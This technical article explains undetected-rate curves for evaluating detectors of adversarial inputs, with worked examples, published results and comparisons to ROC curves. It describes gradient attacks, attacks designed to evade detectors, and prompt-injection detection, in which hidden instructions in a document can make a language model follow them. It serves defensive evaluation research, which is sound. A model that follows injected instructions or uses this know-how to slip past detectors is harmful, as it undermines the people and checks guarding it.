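# Undetected-rate versus false-positive-rate curves for comparing detectors of adversarial inputs

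## Detectors, thresholds and two kinds of error

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. A detector works alongside the model, scoring each input and flagging it if the score exceeds a threshold. Detectors make two kinds of mistakes: they miss some attacks, and they flag some inputs that nobody has tampered with. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. An undetected-rate curve graphs this trade-off, and researchers use it to compare detectors. Several of the terms needed to read the graph come from medical testing.

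### Adversarial inputs

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the usual example of an adversarial input. GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts images into categories, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted the pixel values by .007 on the network's scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

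Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had described the effect a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that an alteration computed for one network could fool another network trained on different images, so the flaw was not specific to one model. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats this weakness as something that needs explaining.

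How can so small a change do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy answer with a simple linear model, which multiplies each of the n numbers in the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker may move each number by at most ε. The best plan is to move it up by ε where the weight is positive and down by ε where the weight is negative, so that every change pushes the sum the same way. If the weights have an average size of m, the sum grows by ε × m × n. With 150,000 numbers in an image, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of .007 (the first two figures are invented), the sum grows by 10.5, although no single number has moved visibly. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. For a neural network the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which is the direction in which each pixel would have to move to increase the network's error, and computes the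 whole alteration in one step:

alteration = ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the input)

Definitions of "adversarial example" differ, and the difference affects every rate computed later. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the undetected-rate curve, formally reserves the term for an altered image that fools the classifier. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a wider definition, first given in a blog post he co-wrote for OpenAI, which covers inputs an attacker intends to cause a mistake, whether or not they succeed. He argues that if only successful attacks counted, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could measure an improvement. This section uses the wider definition, so an attack input remains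 an attack input even when the classifier gets it right.

### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients like the one above. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters, and commonly builds a substitute model, attacks it, and hopes the result also fools the real one. Goodfellow warns that authors use "black box" inconsistently, and this is true of the detection literature. The black-box attacker of Qin and colleagues knows the network's architecture, while the one that Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) define in *RAID* has no internal information.

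An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Goodfellow gives the example of a face-recognition lock, which an intruder can open only if the system mistakes him for someone with access, rather than for another stranger.

The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change to an input that the attacker may make. In the common max-norm version, no pixel may change by more than ε. Other versions limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the change or the number of pixels changed. The bound lets researchers assume that an altered image keeps the original's correct label, so they don't need to ask a person to label each one. Goodfellow calls it a misconception that the bound exists to keep alterations invisible. On that view, ε should be as large as it can be without changing what the picture shows.

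### Why flag an input instead of classifying it correctly

The obvious remedy is a classifier that labels adversarial inputs correctly, but progress on that has been slow. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) reported that the best classifier of the time, trained without extra data, labelled about 79% of images correctly under attack. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and the attack could change pixel values by at most 4/255, or four of the smallest steps in an 8-bit image.

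When a detector flags an input, the system can decline to answer or pass the input to a person, without knowing what the image really shows. Eniser and colleagues say researchers turned to detection because most defences that tried to classify adversarial inputs correctly had failed. Many researchers assumed that detection would be easier.

Tramèr proved that, in one precise sense, detecting adversarial inputs is hardly easier than classifying them correctly. Suppose a classifier with a reject option is perfectly robust around some image x, meaning that it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every alteration of x within distance ε. One can use it to build a new classifier, with no reject option, that correctly labels every alteration within ε/2. The new classifier runs the original on the altered image and uses its label if the original accepts the image. If the original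 rejects it, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the original accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed because x is within that distance and the original accepts x. The label must be correct because the image found is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the original correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance.

For a neural network, however, the search is computationally intractable, so the construction yields no usable classifier. Tramèr uses it to test whether published claims are plausible. He found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers knew how to build. This is a good reason to distrust a very high detection rate, but a weaker reason to give up on detection, because the proof ignores computing time and concerns protection against every alteration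 within the bound. A detector that stops most of the attacks people can actually construct may still be worth having. Flagging even a failed attack can also reveal an attacker early, as noted in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which describes a detector that compares a model's output on an image with its output on simplified copies of that image.

### Scores, thresholds and operating points

A detector first gives each input a score, a single number that is higher for more suspicious inputs. In the method of Qin and colleagues, one network classifies an image, and a second redraws it from the first network's internal description of the chosen class. The score is the distance between the image and the redrawing. If an attacker has altered a handwritten 3 so that the network classifies it as an 8, the redrawing will tend to look like an 8 and lie far from the input.

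The detector flags an input if its score exceeds the threshold and lets it pass otherwise. An operating point is a choice of threshold together with the error rates that result from it. Each threshold that sorts the inputs differently gives the same detector another operating point, so the question "how good is this detector?" is incomplete unless it specifies one.

A small invented example is enough to define the rates. Suppose a detector scores ten ordinary inputs and five attack inputs:

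- ordinary: 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46, 0.72
- attack: 0.25, 0.42, 0.58, 0.66, 0.90

Set the threshold at 0.50. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags:

FPR = ordinary inputs flagged / all ordinary inputs = 1/10 = 10%

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attack inputs that the detector flags, whether or not they fooled the model:

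TPR = attack inputs flagged / all attack inputs = 3/5 = 60%

The miss rate is the rest of the attacks:

miss rate = 1 − TPR = 2/5 = 40%

Other thresholds give other operating points for the same fifteen scores.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.40 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 100% | 0% |

Papers count attacks differently, so their figures may have different denominators even when the name is the same. The "detection rate" in *Feature Squeezing* normally covers only successful attacks, and before testing the detector, Eniser and colleagues discard the attack images that their classifier labels correctly.

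A defender can set the threshold without any attack inputs, which is useful because the defender cannot know what attacks will come. Qin and colleagues scored a set of unaltered images and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores, so that 5% of those images scored above it. *Feature Squeezing* uses much the same rule, with at most 5% of legitimate images above the threshold.

The alternative is to pick the threshold that gives the most correct decisions overall, but this can allow many false positives. A companion paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports results for thresholds that maximised accuracy on a training set. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the TPR was about 99.3% and the FPR was 1.7%. On CIFAR-10 the TPR was 95.3%, but the FPR was 20.3%, so the detector flagged about one ordinary photograph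 in five. The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.5%, the average of 95.3% and 79.7% (the share of ordinary images that passed). This average equals the overall accuracy only when there is one attack for every ordinary image.

Attacks are usually rare in real traffic. Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive and one in a thousand is an attack. At the CIFAR-10 operating point, the detector would flag about 95 of the 100 attacks and about 20,250 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, so fewer than one flag in two hundred would point to an attack. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9% while missing every attack. FPR and TPR avoid this problem because each is calculated from only one of the two groups, so neither depends on how common attacks are. The best threshold does depend on how common they are, as Qin and colleagues note, and *Feature Squeezing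 Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* likewise leaves an operator free to choose a different threshold.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a detector's performance at every threshold, rather than at a single chosen one, by plotting TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. At a very high threshold, the detector flags nothing, which gives the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, through the rows of the table above, until the detector flags everything at the top right corner. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, where the detector flags many attacks and few ordinary inputs. A detector that scored inputs at random would follow the diagonal.

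The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists that it is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient receives a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For detectors, AUROC is the probability that a random attack input scores above a random ordinary input, with a tie counting as one half.

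One can check this by counting pairs. The invented example has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of one attack and one ordinary input. The attack with score 0.25 scores higher than five ordinary inputs, the one with 0.42 higher than eight, those with 0.58 and 0.66 higher than nine each, and the one with 0.90 higher than all ten. The attack therefore scores higher in 41 of the 50 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.82, which matches the measured area under the plotted steps. Hanley and McNeil did the same calculation for a reader who had rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. The abnormal scan was rated higher in 2,642 of 2,958 pairs, counting ties as halves, so the area was 0.893.

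AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calculating it requires no assumptions about how the scores are distributed, and doubling every score would not change the result. It also leaves out the threshold that any detector in use must have. The CIFAR-10 detector with the 20.3% false positive rate had an AUROC of 0.871, but a defender who knew only the AUROC could not have told how many ordinary photographs the detector would stop.

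Suppose a second detector, at the threshold its makers recommend, flags 90% of attacks and 25% of ordinary inputs, while the first flags 60% and 10%. The second catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, and changing either detector's threshold could bring its rates closer to the other's. The TPRs also don't show how many of the missed attacks would have fooled the model, which the undetected rate measures. These figures alone therefore can't establish which detector protects the model better.

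## The undetected rate: attacks that succeed and are not flagged

A true positive rate counts every attack that a detector flags, including attacks that the model would have labelled correctly anyway. Qin and colleagues considered this a poor way to compare detectors because a failed attack doesn't need to be detected. In a paper they posted in July 2019 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, they proposed measuring the undetected rate, which is the share of attacks that fool the model and get past the detector.

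### The definition, term by term

Suppose researchers attempt N attacks. In each one, x′ is the altered image, y is its correct label and f(x′) is the label that the classifier gives it. The detector's score is d(x′) and the threshold is θ, so d(x′) ≤ θ means that the detector lets the image pass. In a targeted attack there is also a label t that the attacker wants, which Qin and colleagues drew at random from the wrong labels. The two versions of the rate are:

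targeted undetected rate = (attacks with f(x′) = t and d(x′) ≤ θ) / N

untargeted undetected rate = (attacks with f(x′) ≠ y and d(x′) ≤ θ) / N

Both conditions must hold for the same image. The denominator is all N attempts, including failures. Without the condition on d, each formula gives the attack success rate, so the undetected rate can't exceed that rate, and it can't exceed the miss rate either. A lower figure is better for the defender, but Qin and colleagues point out that the same number can be used to rate attacks, in which case higher is better.

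The five invented attack inputs from the previous section had scores of 0.25, 0.42, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.90. Suppose those with scores of 0.42, 0.66 and 0.90 fooled the model and the other two did not. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector misses the attacks at 0.25 and 0.42, so the miss rate is 40%. But the model labelled the input at 0.25 correctly. Only the attack at 0.42 both succeeded and was not flagged, so the undetected rate is one in five, or 20%.

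The targeted version of the formula can understate the harm. If an attacker wants the classifier to read a handwritten 3 as an 8 and it reads a 5 instead, the attack counts as a failure even though the classifier was wrong. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) distinguishes the attacker's view of success from that of the system's designer, who does not know the target label and may count any changed prediction as a successful attack. The two views are the same for untargeted attacks.

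### The reconstruction detector and its results on MNIST

Qin and colleagues measured the undetected rate of their redrawing detector from the previous section, which scores an image by the Euclidean distance between it and the network's drawing of it. The idea came from *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018), which used it with capsule networks. In these networks, small groups of units called capsules each output a list of numbers. The top level has one capsule per class, and each one's numbers describe whether its digit is present and what this example of it looks like. The network draws the image using only the winning capsule's numbers, with those of every other capsule set to zero. For ordinary digits, Qin and colleagues found that drawing from the correct capsule gave a much smaller distance than drawing from an incorrect one.

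The three networks compared have equal numbers of parameters and similar accuracy on ordinary images. CapsNet is the capsule network. CNN+CR is a conventional convolutional network whose last hidden layer has one group of units for each class, and it reconstructs the input image using only the predicted class's group. CNN+R uses the whole layer, without marking which class was predicted. Each network had its own threshold, set to give a false positive rate of 5% on validation images.

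The attacks were white-box but aimed only at the classifier. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack from the previous section. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps. All three could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for a change that fools the classifier but is small overall. The MNIST results below list the attack success rate first and the undetected rate second.

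| Attack | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted FGSM | 3% / 0% | 16% / 0% | 37% / 0% |
| Targeted BIM | 82% / 0% | 93% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Targeted PGD | 86% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Targeted CW | 99% / 2% | 89% / 8% | 100% / 47% |
| Untargeted FGSM | 11% / 0% | 85% / 0% | 64% / 0% |
| Untargeted BIM | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Untargeted PGD | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
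| Untargeted CW | 100% / 19% | 100% / 28% | 100% / 63% |

The last row is the easiest to interpret because the untargeted CW attack fooled all three networks every time, so the differences between 19%, 28% and 63% come only from the detectors. Drawing from the chosen class alone seems to have helped a great deal.

The first row is much less informative. Targeted FGSM fooled CapsNet in only 3% of attempts, so a detector that never flagged anything would have had an undetected rate of 3%, little worse than the reported 0%. CapsNet and CNN+CR both have an undetected rate of 0% under untargeted FGSM, but the attack fooled CapsNet in only 11% of attempts and CNN+CR in 85%, so CapsNet's detector had far fewer successful attacks to catch.

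These 2019 results come from one of the easiest image collections and overstate how well the method works. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the untargeted CW attack again succeeded every time, and the undetected rates were 94%, 90% and 95%. Qin and colleagues attribute these high rates to the Euclidean distance, which is a less meaningful measure of visual similarity for colour photographs. Even on MNIST, the attacks they designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier did far better, though some of the resulting images resembled the target class.

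### The same quantity under other names

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) credits Qin and colleagues with proposing the undetected rate. Qin and colleagues coined the name, but Malinin and Gales had described the same quantity seven months earlier, in December 2018, as the Joint Success Rate.

They call an input "positive" if the detector accepts it as natural, which swaps the names of the axes. Their detector flags inputs on which the model is uncertain, so an input is positive if its uncertainty is below the threshold.

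| With "positive" meaning natural | With "positive" meaning flagged |
|---|---|
| True positive rate | 1 − false positive rate |
| False negative rate | False positive rate |
| False positive rate | Miss rate |
| Joint Success Rate | Undetected rate |

Malinin and Gales compute the Joint Success Rate by taking their false positive rate and counting every failed attack as zero. They plot the Joint Success Rate against their true positive rate. Swapping the axes of that plot and replacing the true positive rate with one minus that rate gives an undetected-rate curve.

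*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) also reduces the plot to a single number, taken at the threshold where the Joint Success Rate equals the false negative rate. In ordinary terms, this is the equal-error point, where the undetected rate equals the false positive rate. The paper reports 0.25 for one of its models on CIFAR-10, against 0.5 for the models it was compared with. Lower is better, but at 0.25 the detector still rejected a quarter of ordinary images. A defender who can tolerate only 5% false positives can't tell from this number how many attacks would get through at the threshold that gives 5%.

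In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) fix the false positive rate and report SR@N, the fraction of targeted attacks that fool the model without being flagged when that rate is N%. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that all the attacks fooled the model and the detector flagged 6% of them, or that 94% fooled the model and the detector flagged none.

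*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) computes an overall attack success rate for malicious programs that must evade both a classifier and a second system, which looks for programs unlike those in the training data. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels the program harmless and the second system does not rank it among the k most unusual samples, which go to a human analyst. The analyst's workload sets the cutoff instead of a fixed threshold, and a larger k makes evasion harder.

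### Splitting the rate into two factors

Let N be the number of attempted attacks, S the number that fool the model, and U the number that fool the model and pass the detector. Then, as long as S is not zero,

U / N = (S / N) × (U / S)

or in words,

undetected rate = attack success rate × pass rate of successful attacks

In the invented example this is 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5, or 20%. The miss rate covers failed attacks as well as successful ones, so it can replace the pass rate only if the detector misses both at the same rate. Using it here would give the wrong result, 3/5 × 2/5 = 24%.

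*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Biswas ran the injected documents through two small language models and checked whether they followed the hidden instructions. The injections that the detectors missed worked at the same rate as those they caught. The shortcut would therefore be roughly right for these detectors, but the equal rates also mean that the detectors were no better at catching injections that worked than ones that failed.

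Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, write the undetected rate as the attack success rate times the false negative rate, which covers successful attacks only. One of their detectors looks for unusual patterns in the spatial frequencies of an image, without access to the classifier. They tested it on CIFAR-10 images against AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, at several perturbation bounds.

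| Perturbation bound | Attack success rate | Pass rate of successful attacks | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 5.8% |

Smaller alterations are harder to detect, but they also fool the classifier less often. Between the last two rows, the share of successful attacks that the detector misses rises from 22.7% to 46.7%, but the undetected rate falls by about half because far fewer attacks succeed. An attacker choosing from this table would pick 1/255. Someone who tested only at 8/255, the usual bound in the literature, would conclude that the detector stopped every attack.

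The paper's table gives F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, but no false positive rates. If the test sets contained as many ordinary images as attacks, those scores imply that the detector flagged about 4% of ordinary images at 8/255 and about 41% in each of the last two rows. An undetected rate of 5.8% is not very impressive with that many false positives.

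### Does the detector deserve the credit?

One objection to judging detectors by the undetected rate is that a useless detector can score well. If attacks rarely fool the classifier, a detector that never flags anything will have a low undetected rate and a false positive rate of zero.

The results of Qin and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, come close to this. Under targeted FGSM, the undetected rates were 5% for CapsNet, 13% for CNN+CR and 16% for CNN+R, and the attack success rates were 7%, 19% and 23%. Dividing the undetected rate by the success rate gives a pass rate of around 70% for each network (the published figures are rounded). The three detectors were therefore about equally poor, and CapsNet's undetected rate was about a third of CNN+R's because fewer attacks fooled its classifier.

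A model that is fooled less often can still have a higher undetected rate. Untargeted PGD on the same pictures fooled CapsNet 87% of the time and CNN+CR 100% of the time, but the undetected rates were 51% for CapsNet and 24% for CNN+CR. CapsNet's rate was higher because its detector missed about 59% of successful attacks, compared with 24% for CNN+CR.

Malinin and Gales would answer that the credit is deserved. They argue that an attack on a deployed system succeeds only if it changes the prediction and evades detection, and that a standard ROC curve gives the system no credit for robustness. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which reports both factors and their product, likewise argues that neither factor alone would describe the defended system. For example, a bank that reads cheques by machine has little reason to care whether the classifier or the detector stopped a forged one.

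This seems right for anyone choosing a complete system. It is less useful to someone who wants a detector for a model they already have, because they would get the detector without the robustness of the researchers' classifier. The pass rate of successful attacks is closer to what that person needs. But attacks that fool a robust classifier may be quite different from those that fool a weak one, so the pass rates of two detectors can be measured on different kinds of input. And if only 3% of attempts succeed, the pass rate is calculated from very few images.

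If two detectors guard the same model and face the same attack inputs, the attack success rate is the same for both, so the undetected rate ranks them exactly as the pass rate would. One curve for each detector is then enough, with the attack success rate stated once. If the classifier or the perturbation bound differs between curves, or if researchers tailor the attack to each detector, the attack success rate can change too, and they should publish both it and the pass rate. They should also publish both whenever few attacks succeed, since a low undetected rate is then weak evidence that the detector works.

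This takes almost no extra work, because the counts N, S and U at each threshold are enough to calculate all three rates. Malinin and Gales (2019) did something similar, plotting the attack success rate, the AUROC for successful attacks only and the Joint Success Rate side by side.

### When the detector is the model under attack

The definition assumes that a detector guards a separate model. A program that spots AI-generated images does not fit, because the detector is itself the model the attacker wants to fool. An attack on a generated image succeeds if the program fails to flag it as AI-generated, so the definition's two conditions, that the attack succeeds and that it is not flagged, are the same. The undetected rate and the attack success rate therefore both equal the miss rate on attacked images. The pass rate is always 100%, so splitting the undetected rate into attack success rate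 and pass rate is useless.

Prompt-injection detectors differ in this respect because an injection that gets past the detector can still fail to make the language model behind it follow the injected instructions.

*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) tests four such detectors but does not report an attack success rate, because that rate can't distinguish a powerful attack from a detector that was weak to begin with. Suppose a detector misses 30% of unaltered generated images and 50% of those an attacker has altered. The attack success rate is 50%, but most of the missed images might have passed without any attack.

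Mavali and colleagues instead report the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate. This is one minus the miss rate at that threshold, so on its own it has the same weakness. They solve the problem by also reporting results for unaltered images. Their four detectors had an average AUROC of 87.5% on unaltered images and approximately zero under one of the attacks, so that attack was clearly responsible for the poor detection.

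An attacker may also want to alter a real photograph so that the detector calls it generated. The undetected rate does not count such attacks, because they succeed by being flagged.

### An undetected rate with no attacker

The untargeted formula counts every input that is misclassified and not flagged, whether or not an alteration caused the error, so the rate can be above zero even when nobody has altered anything. On ordinary MNIST images, Qin and colleagues reported error rates of 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.6% for their three networks, CapsNet, CNN+CR and CNN+R, with undetected rates of 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so CapsNet misclassified about 60 and its detector failed to flag about 20 of them.

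The 0.2% is negligible compared with the 19% under the CW attack. It would matter if the classifier made many more mistakes of its own, or if a paper claimed an undetected rate of a fraction of a percent.

Qin and colleagues also use the undetected rate to study accidental damage, where it measures how many wrong answers reach the user, whatever caused them. On digits with altered contrast, CapsNet mislabelled 92.0%, but its detector caught nearly all of the errors. CNN+R mislabelled 73.4% and had an undetected rate of 49.4%.

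*A Few Large Shifts* counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so every error counted appeared after the input was altered.

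## Computing the curve and reading it

Each undetected rate in the previous section comes from a single threshold. Qin and colleagues also proposed plotting the undetected rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, which shows how much false alarms increase with each reduction in undetected attacks.

### The procedure

The classifier, the detector, the attack and the perturbation bound must stay fixed throughout, because changing any of them gives a different curve.

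1. Score the ordinary inputs. Run the detector on a set of unattacked inputs and keep every score.
2. Score the attacks. Make N attempts against the model and score every resulting input, including those from attempts that failed.
3. Mark which attacks succeeded. Next to each attack's score, record whether the model made the error the attacker wanted.
4. Sweep the threshold. Start at the highest score in either group, where the detector flags nothing, and move down through every distinct score until the detector flags everything.
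5. Record both rates at each threshold. The false positive rate is the number of ordinary inputs above the threshold divided by all ordinary inputs. The undetected rate is the number of successful attacks at or below the threshold divided by N.
6. Plot the points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the undetected rate on the vertical axis, and join them in order of threshold.

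Most of the work is in the first three steps. The sweep only recounts stored scores, so a complete curve takes hardly more work than a single operating point. Each attack's score and success mark must be kept together, because step 5 cannot be done with only the overall attack success rate and a list of scores.

Any two thresholds between the same pair of neighbouring scores flag the same inputs, so only the distinct scores need to be tried as thresholds. Some researchers instead use an evenly spaced grid. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, for instance, varied the threshold from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.4, which gives 51 values if both ends are included. A grid is simpler, but it can miss useful operating points where many scores fall within one step.

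The *det_curve* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, takes scores and true labels and returns the false positive rate and the miss rate at each threshold. If the only attack inputs given to it are successful ones, the miss rate is the fraction of successful attacks that get past the detector. Multiplying that fraction by the attack success rate gives the undetected rate.

### A worked example

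Suppose a detector gives ten ordinary inputs and ten attack inputs these invented scores:

- ordinary: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8
- successful attacks: 2, 4, 5, 5, 7, 7, 9, 9
- failed attacks: 3, 3

Eight of ten attempts fooled the model, so the attack success rate is 80%. At a threshold of 4, the detector flags the ordinary inputs that scored 5, 6 and 8, so the false positive rate is 3/10, or 30%. The detector misses two successful attacks, which scored 2 and 4, because it flags only scores above the threshold. The undetected rate is therefore two out of all ten attempts, or 20%.

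The same counts at every threshold give the whole curve.

| Threshold | Ordinary inputs flagged | Successful attacks not flagged | FPR | Undetected rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 8 | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
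| 2 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A defender can read the curve in either direction. If they can accept a false positive rate of 10%, they look up from 10% on the horizontal axis and find that 40% of attacks will succeed unflagged. If they can instead accept an undetected rate of 20%, they look across from 20% on the vertical axis and find a false positive rate of 30%.

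The slope of the curve shows how much the undetected rate falls for each added point of false positives. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 6 reduces the undetected rate by 20 percentage points and raises the false-positive rate by 10. Lowering it from 4 to 3 reduces the undetected rate by only 10 points and raises the false-positive rate by 20. A threshold of 5 is a worse choice than 6 because it flags twice as many ordinary inputs and stops no more of the successful attacks.

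How to join the points matters when there are so few. A straight line between the points for thresholds 6 and 4 passes through a false positive rate of 20% and an undetected rate of 30%, but no single threshold gives that pair. A defender could reach it on average by tossing a coin for each input to choose between the two thresholds. With a single threshold, the lowest undetected rate is 40% if the false positive rate can be at most 20%, as a stepped line would show. With thousands of inputs, the steps are small and the choice between a straight and a stepped line hardly matters.

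### Why the miss rate is higher

At thresholds of 8, 6, 4 and 3 the miss rates are 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%, each 20 points above the undetected rate. The gap comes from the two failed attacks, which both scored 3, so the detector lets them through at any threshold of 3 or more. At a threshold of 2 the detector flags both, and the gap disappears. In general,

miss rate − undetected rate = failed attacks not flagged / N

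A wide gap isn't necessarily a fault in the detector. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on prompt injection, treats leaving failed attacks unflagged as desirable. It comes from a different group than the one that proposed the undetected rate. A document with a hidden instruction may still contain work that the user wants done, and if the language model would have ignored the instruction anyway, rejecting the document only prevents that work.

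Their detector uses the model's attention, which is the weight it puts on each part of its input, to predict whether the text contains an injected instruction and whether the model would follow it. The detector rejects the text only if both answers are yes. *BASIS* scores the result with two rates. The first is the share of all attacks that succeed and are not rejected, which is the undetected rate. The second is the share of failed attacks that the detector rejects, where lower is better. On the second rate, the invented detector does perfectly at thresholds from 3 up, since it flags neither failed attack. A security team that wants early warning of an attacker would want both flagged, but the undetected-rate curve is the same whichever view one takes.

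### Shape and endpoints

The curve never rises from left to right. When the threshold falls, the detector still flags everything it flagged before, and perhaps more, so the number of flagged ordinary inputs cannot fall and the number of unflagged successful attacks cannot rise. If a plotted curve rises anywhere, either the calculation contains an error or the researchers ran a different attack at each threshold.

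With the threshold at or above the highest score, the detector flags nothing. The false positive rate is zero and every successful attack gets through, so the curve starts on the vertical axis at the attack success rate, which is 80% in the example. It then drops to 60% while the false positive rate is still zero, because two successful attacks scored higher than any ordinary input. At the other end, the detector flags everything, so the false positive rate is 100% and the undetected rate is zero. In the example, the undetected rate reaches zero earlier, at a false positive rate of 90%.

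A curve's starting height depends on the attack and the classifier, not on the detector. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, white-box Carlini-Wagner attacks fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier 78.0% of the time and black-box ones 1.6% of the time, so the two curves start far apart. At a false positive rate of 5%, the paper's system reduced the white-box undetected rate to 4.6%.

A detector that ignores its input and flags a random share p of everything provides a useful reference line. Its false positive rate is p and its undetected rate is the attack success rate times (1 − p), so the line runs straight from the attack success rate at the left to zero at the right. In the example, the attack success rate is 80%, so random flagging at 10%, 30% and 50% would leave undetected rates of 72%, 56% and 40%. The detector's undetected rates at the same false positive rates are 40%, 20% and 10%. If the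 reference line started at 100% instead, a detector no better than chance could appear to beat it.

A reader can also compare attacks on the same detector, where a higher curve means a stronger attack. This ranking may differ from a ranking by success rate. On CIFAR-10, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* found that EAD, an attack that limits the total change summed over all pixels, fooled the classifier 100% of the time, while PGD fooled it 49.3% of the time. But PGD had the higher undetected rate at the same false positive rate, because the detectors caught so many of the EAD images.

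### When the curve is an upside-down ROC curve

If every attack succeeds, there are no failed attacks to make the miss rate differ from the undetected rate. Then

undetected rate = miss rate = 1 − TPR

and the undetected-rate curve is exactly the ROC curve turned upside down. The horizontal axis is the same, and each point that was a certain distance below the top of one plot is the same distance above the bottom of the other. The two plots contain the same information. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* relies on this when it compares its system with two earlier detectors. It takes their figures from another group's paper and treats one minus the true positive rate as the undetected rate, on the grounds that nearly all of the attacks on them had succeeded.

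That shortcut would have been badly wrong for its own system under PGD. About half of the attempts failed, so the undetected-rate curve would start at 49.3%, while an upside-down ROC curve would start at 100%.

When some attacks fail, the undetected-rate curve can be derived exactly from an ROC curve whose true positive rate is calculated over successful attacks only. Turning that ROC curve upside down gives the pass rate (1 minus the true positive rate), and multiplying the pass rate by the attack success rate gives the undetected rate. This applies the previous section's split of the undetected rate at every threshold. At a threshold of 6 in the example, a pass rate of 50% times an attack success rate of 80% gives the 40% in the table.

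The ordinary ROC curve can improve even when the detector catches no more successful attacks. Suppose the designer changes the detector in the example so that the two failed attacks score 10 instead of 3, and every other score stays the same. At thresholds of 8, 6, 4 and 3, the true positive rate rises by 20 points, from 20%, 40%, 60% and 70% to 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%. This makes the ROC curve look much better. But the same successful attacks get through as before, so the undetected-rate curve does not change.

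### Detectors that cannot reach a false positive rate of zero

A detector with one score can always reach a false positive rate of zero, if necessary by setting the threshold so high that it flags nothing. A detector that combines a score with fixed rules may not reach zero, because the rules can still flag clean inputs however high the threshold is.

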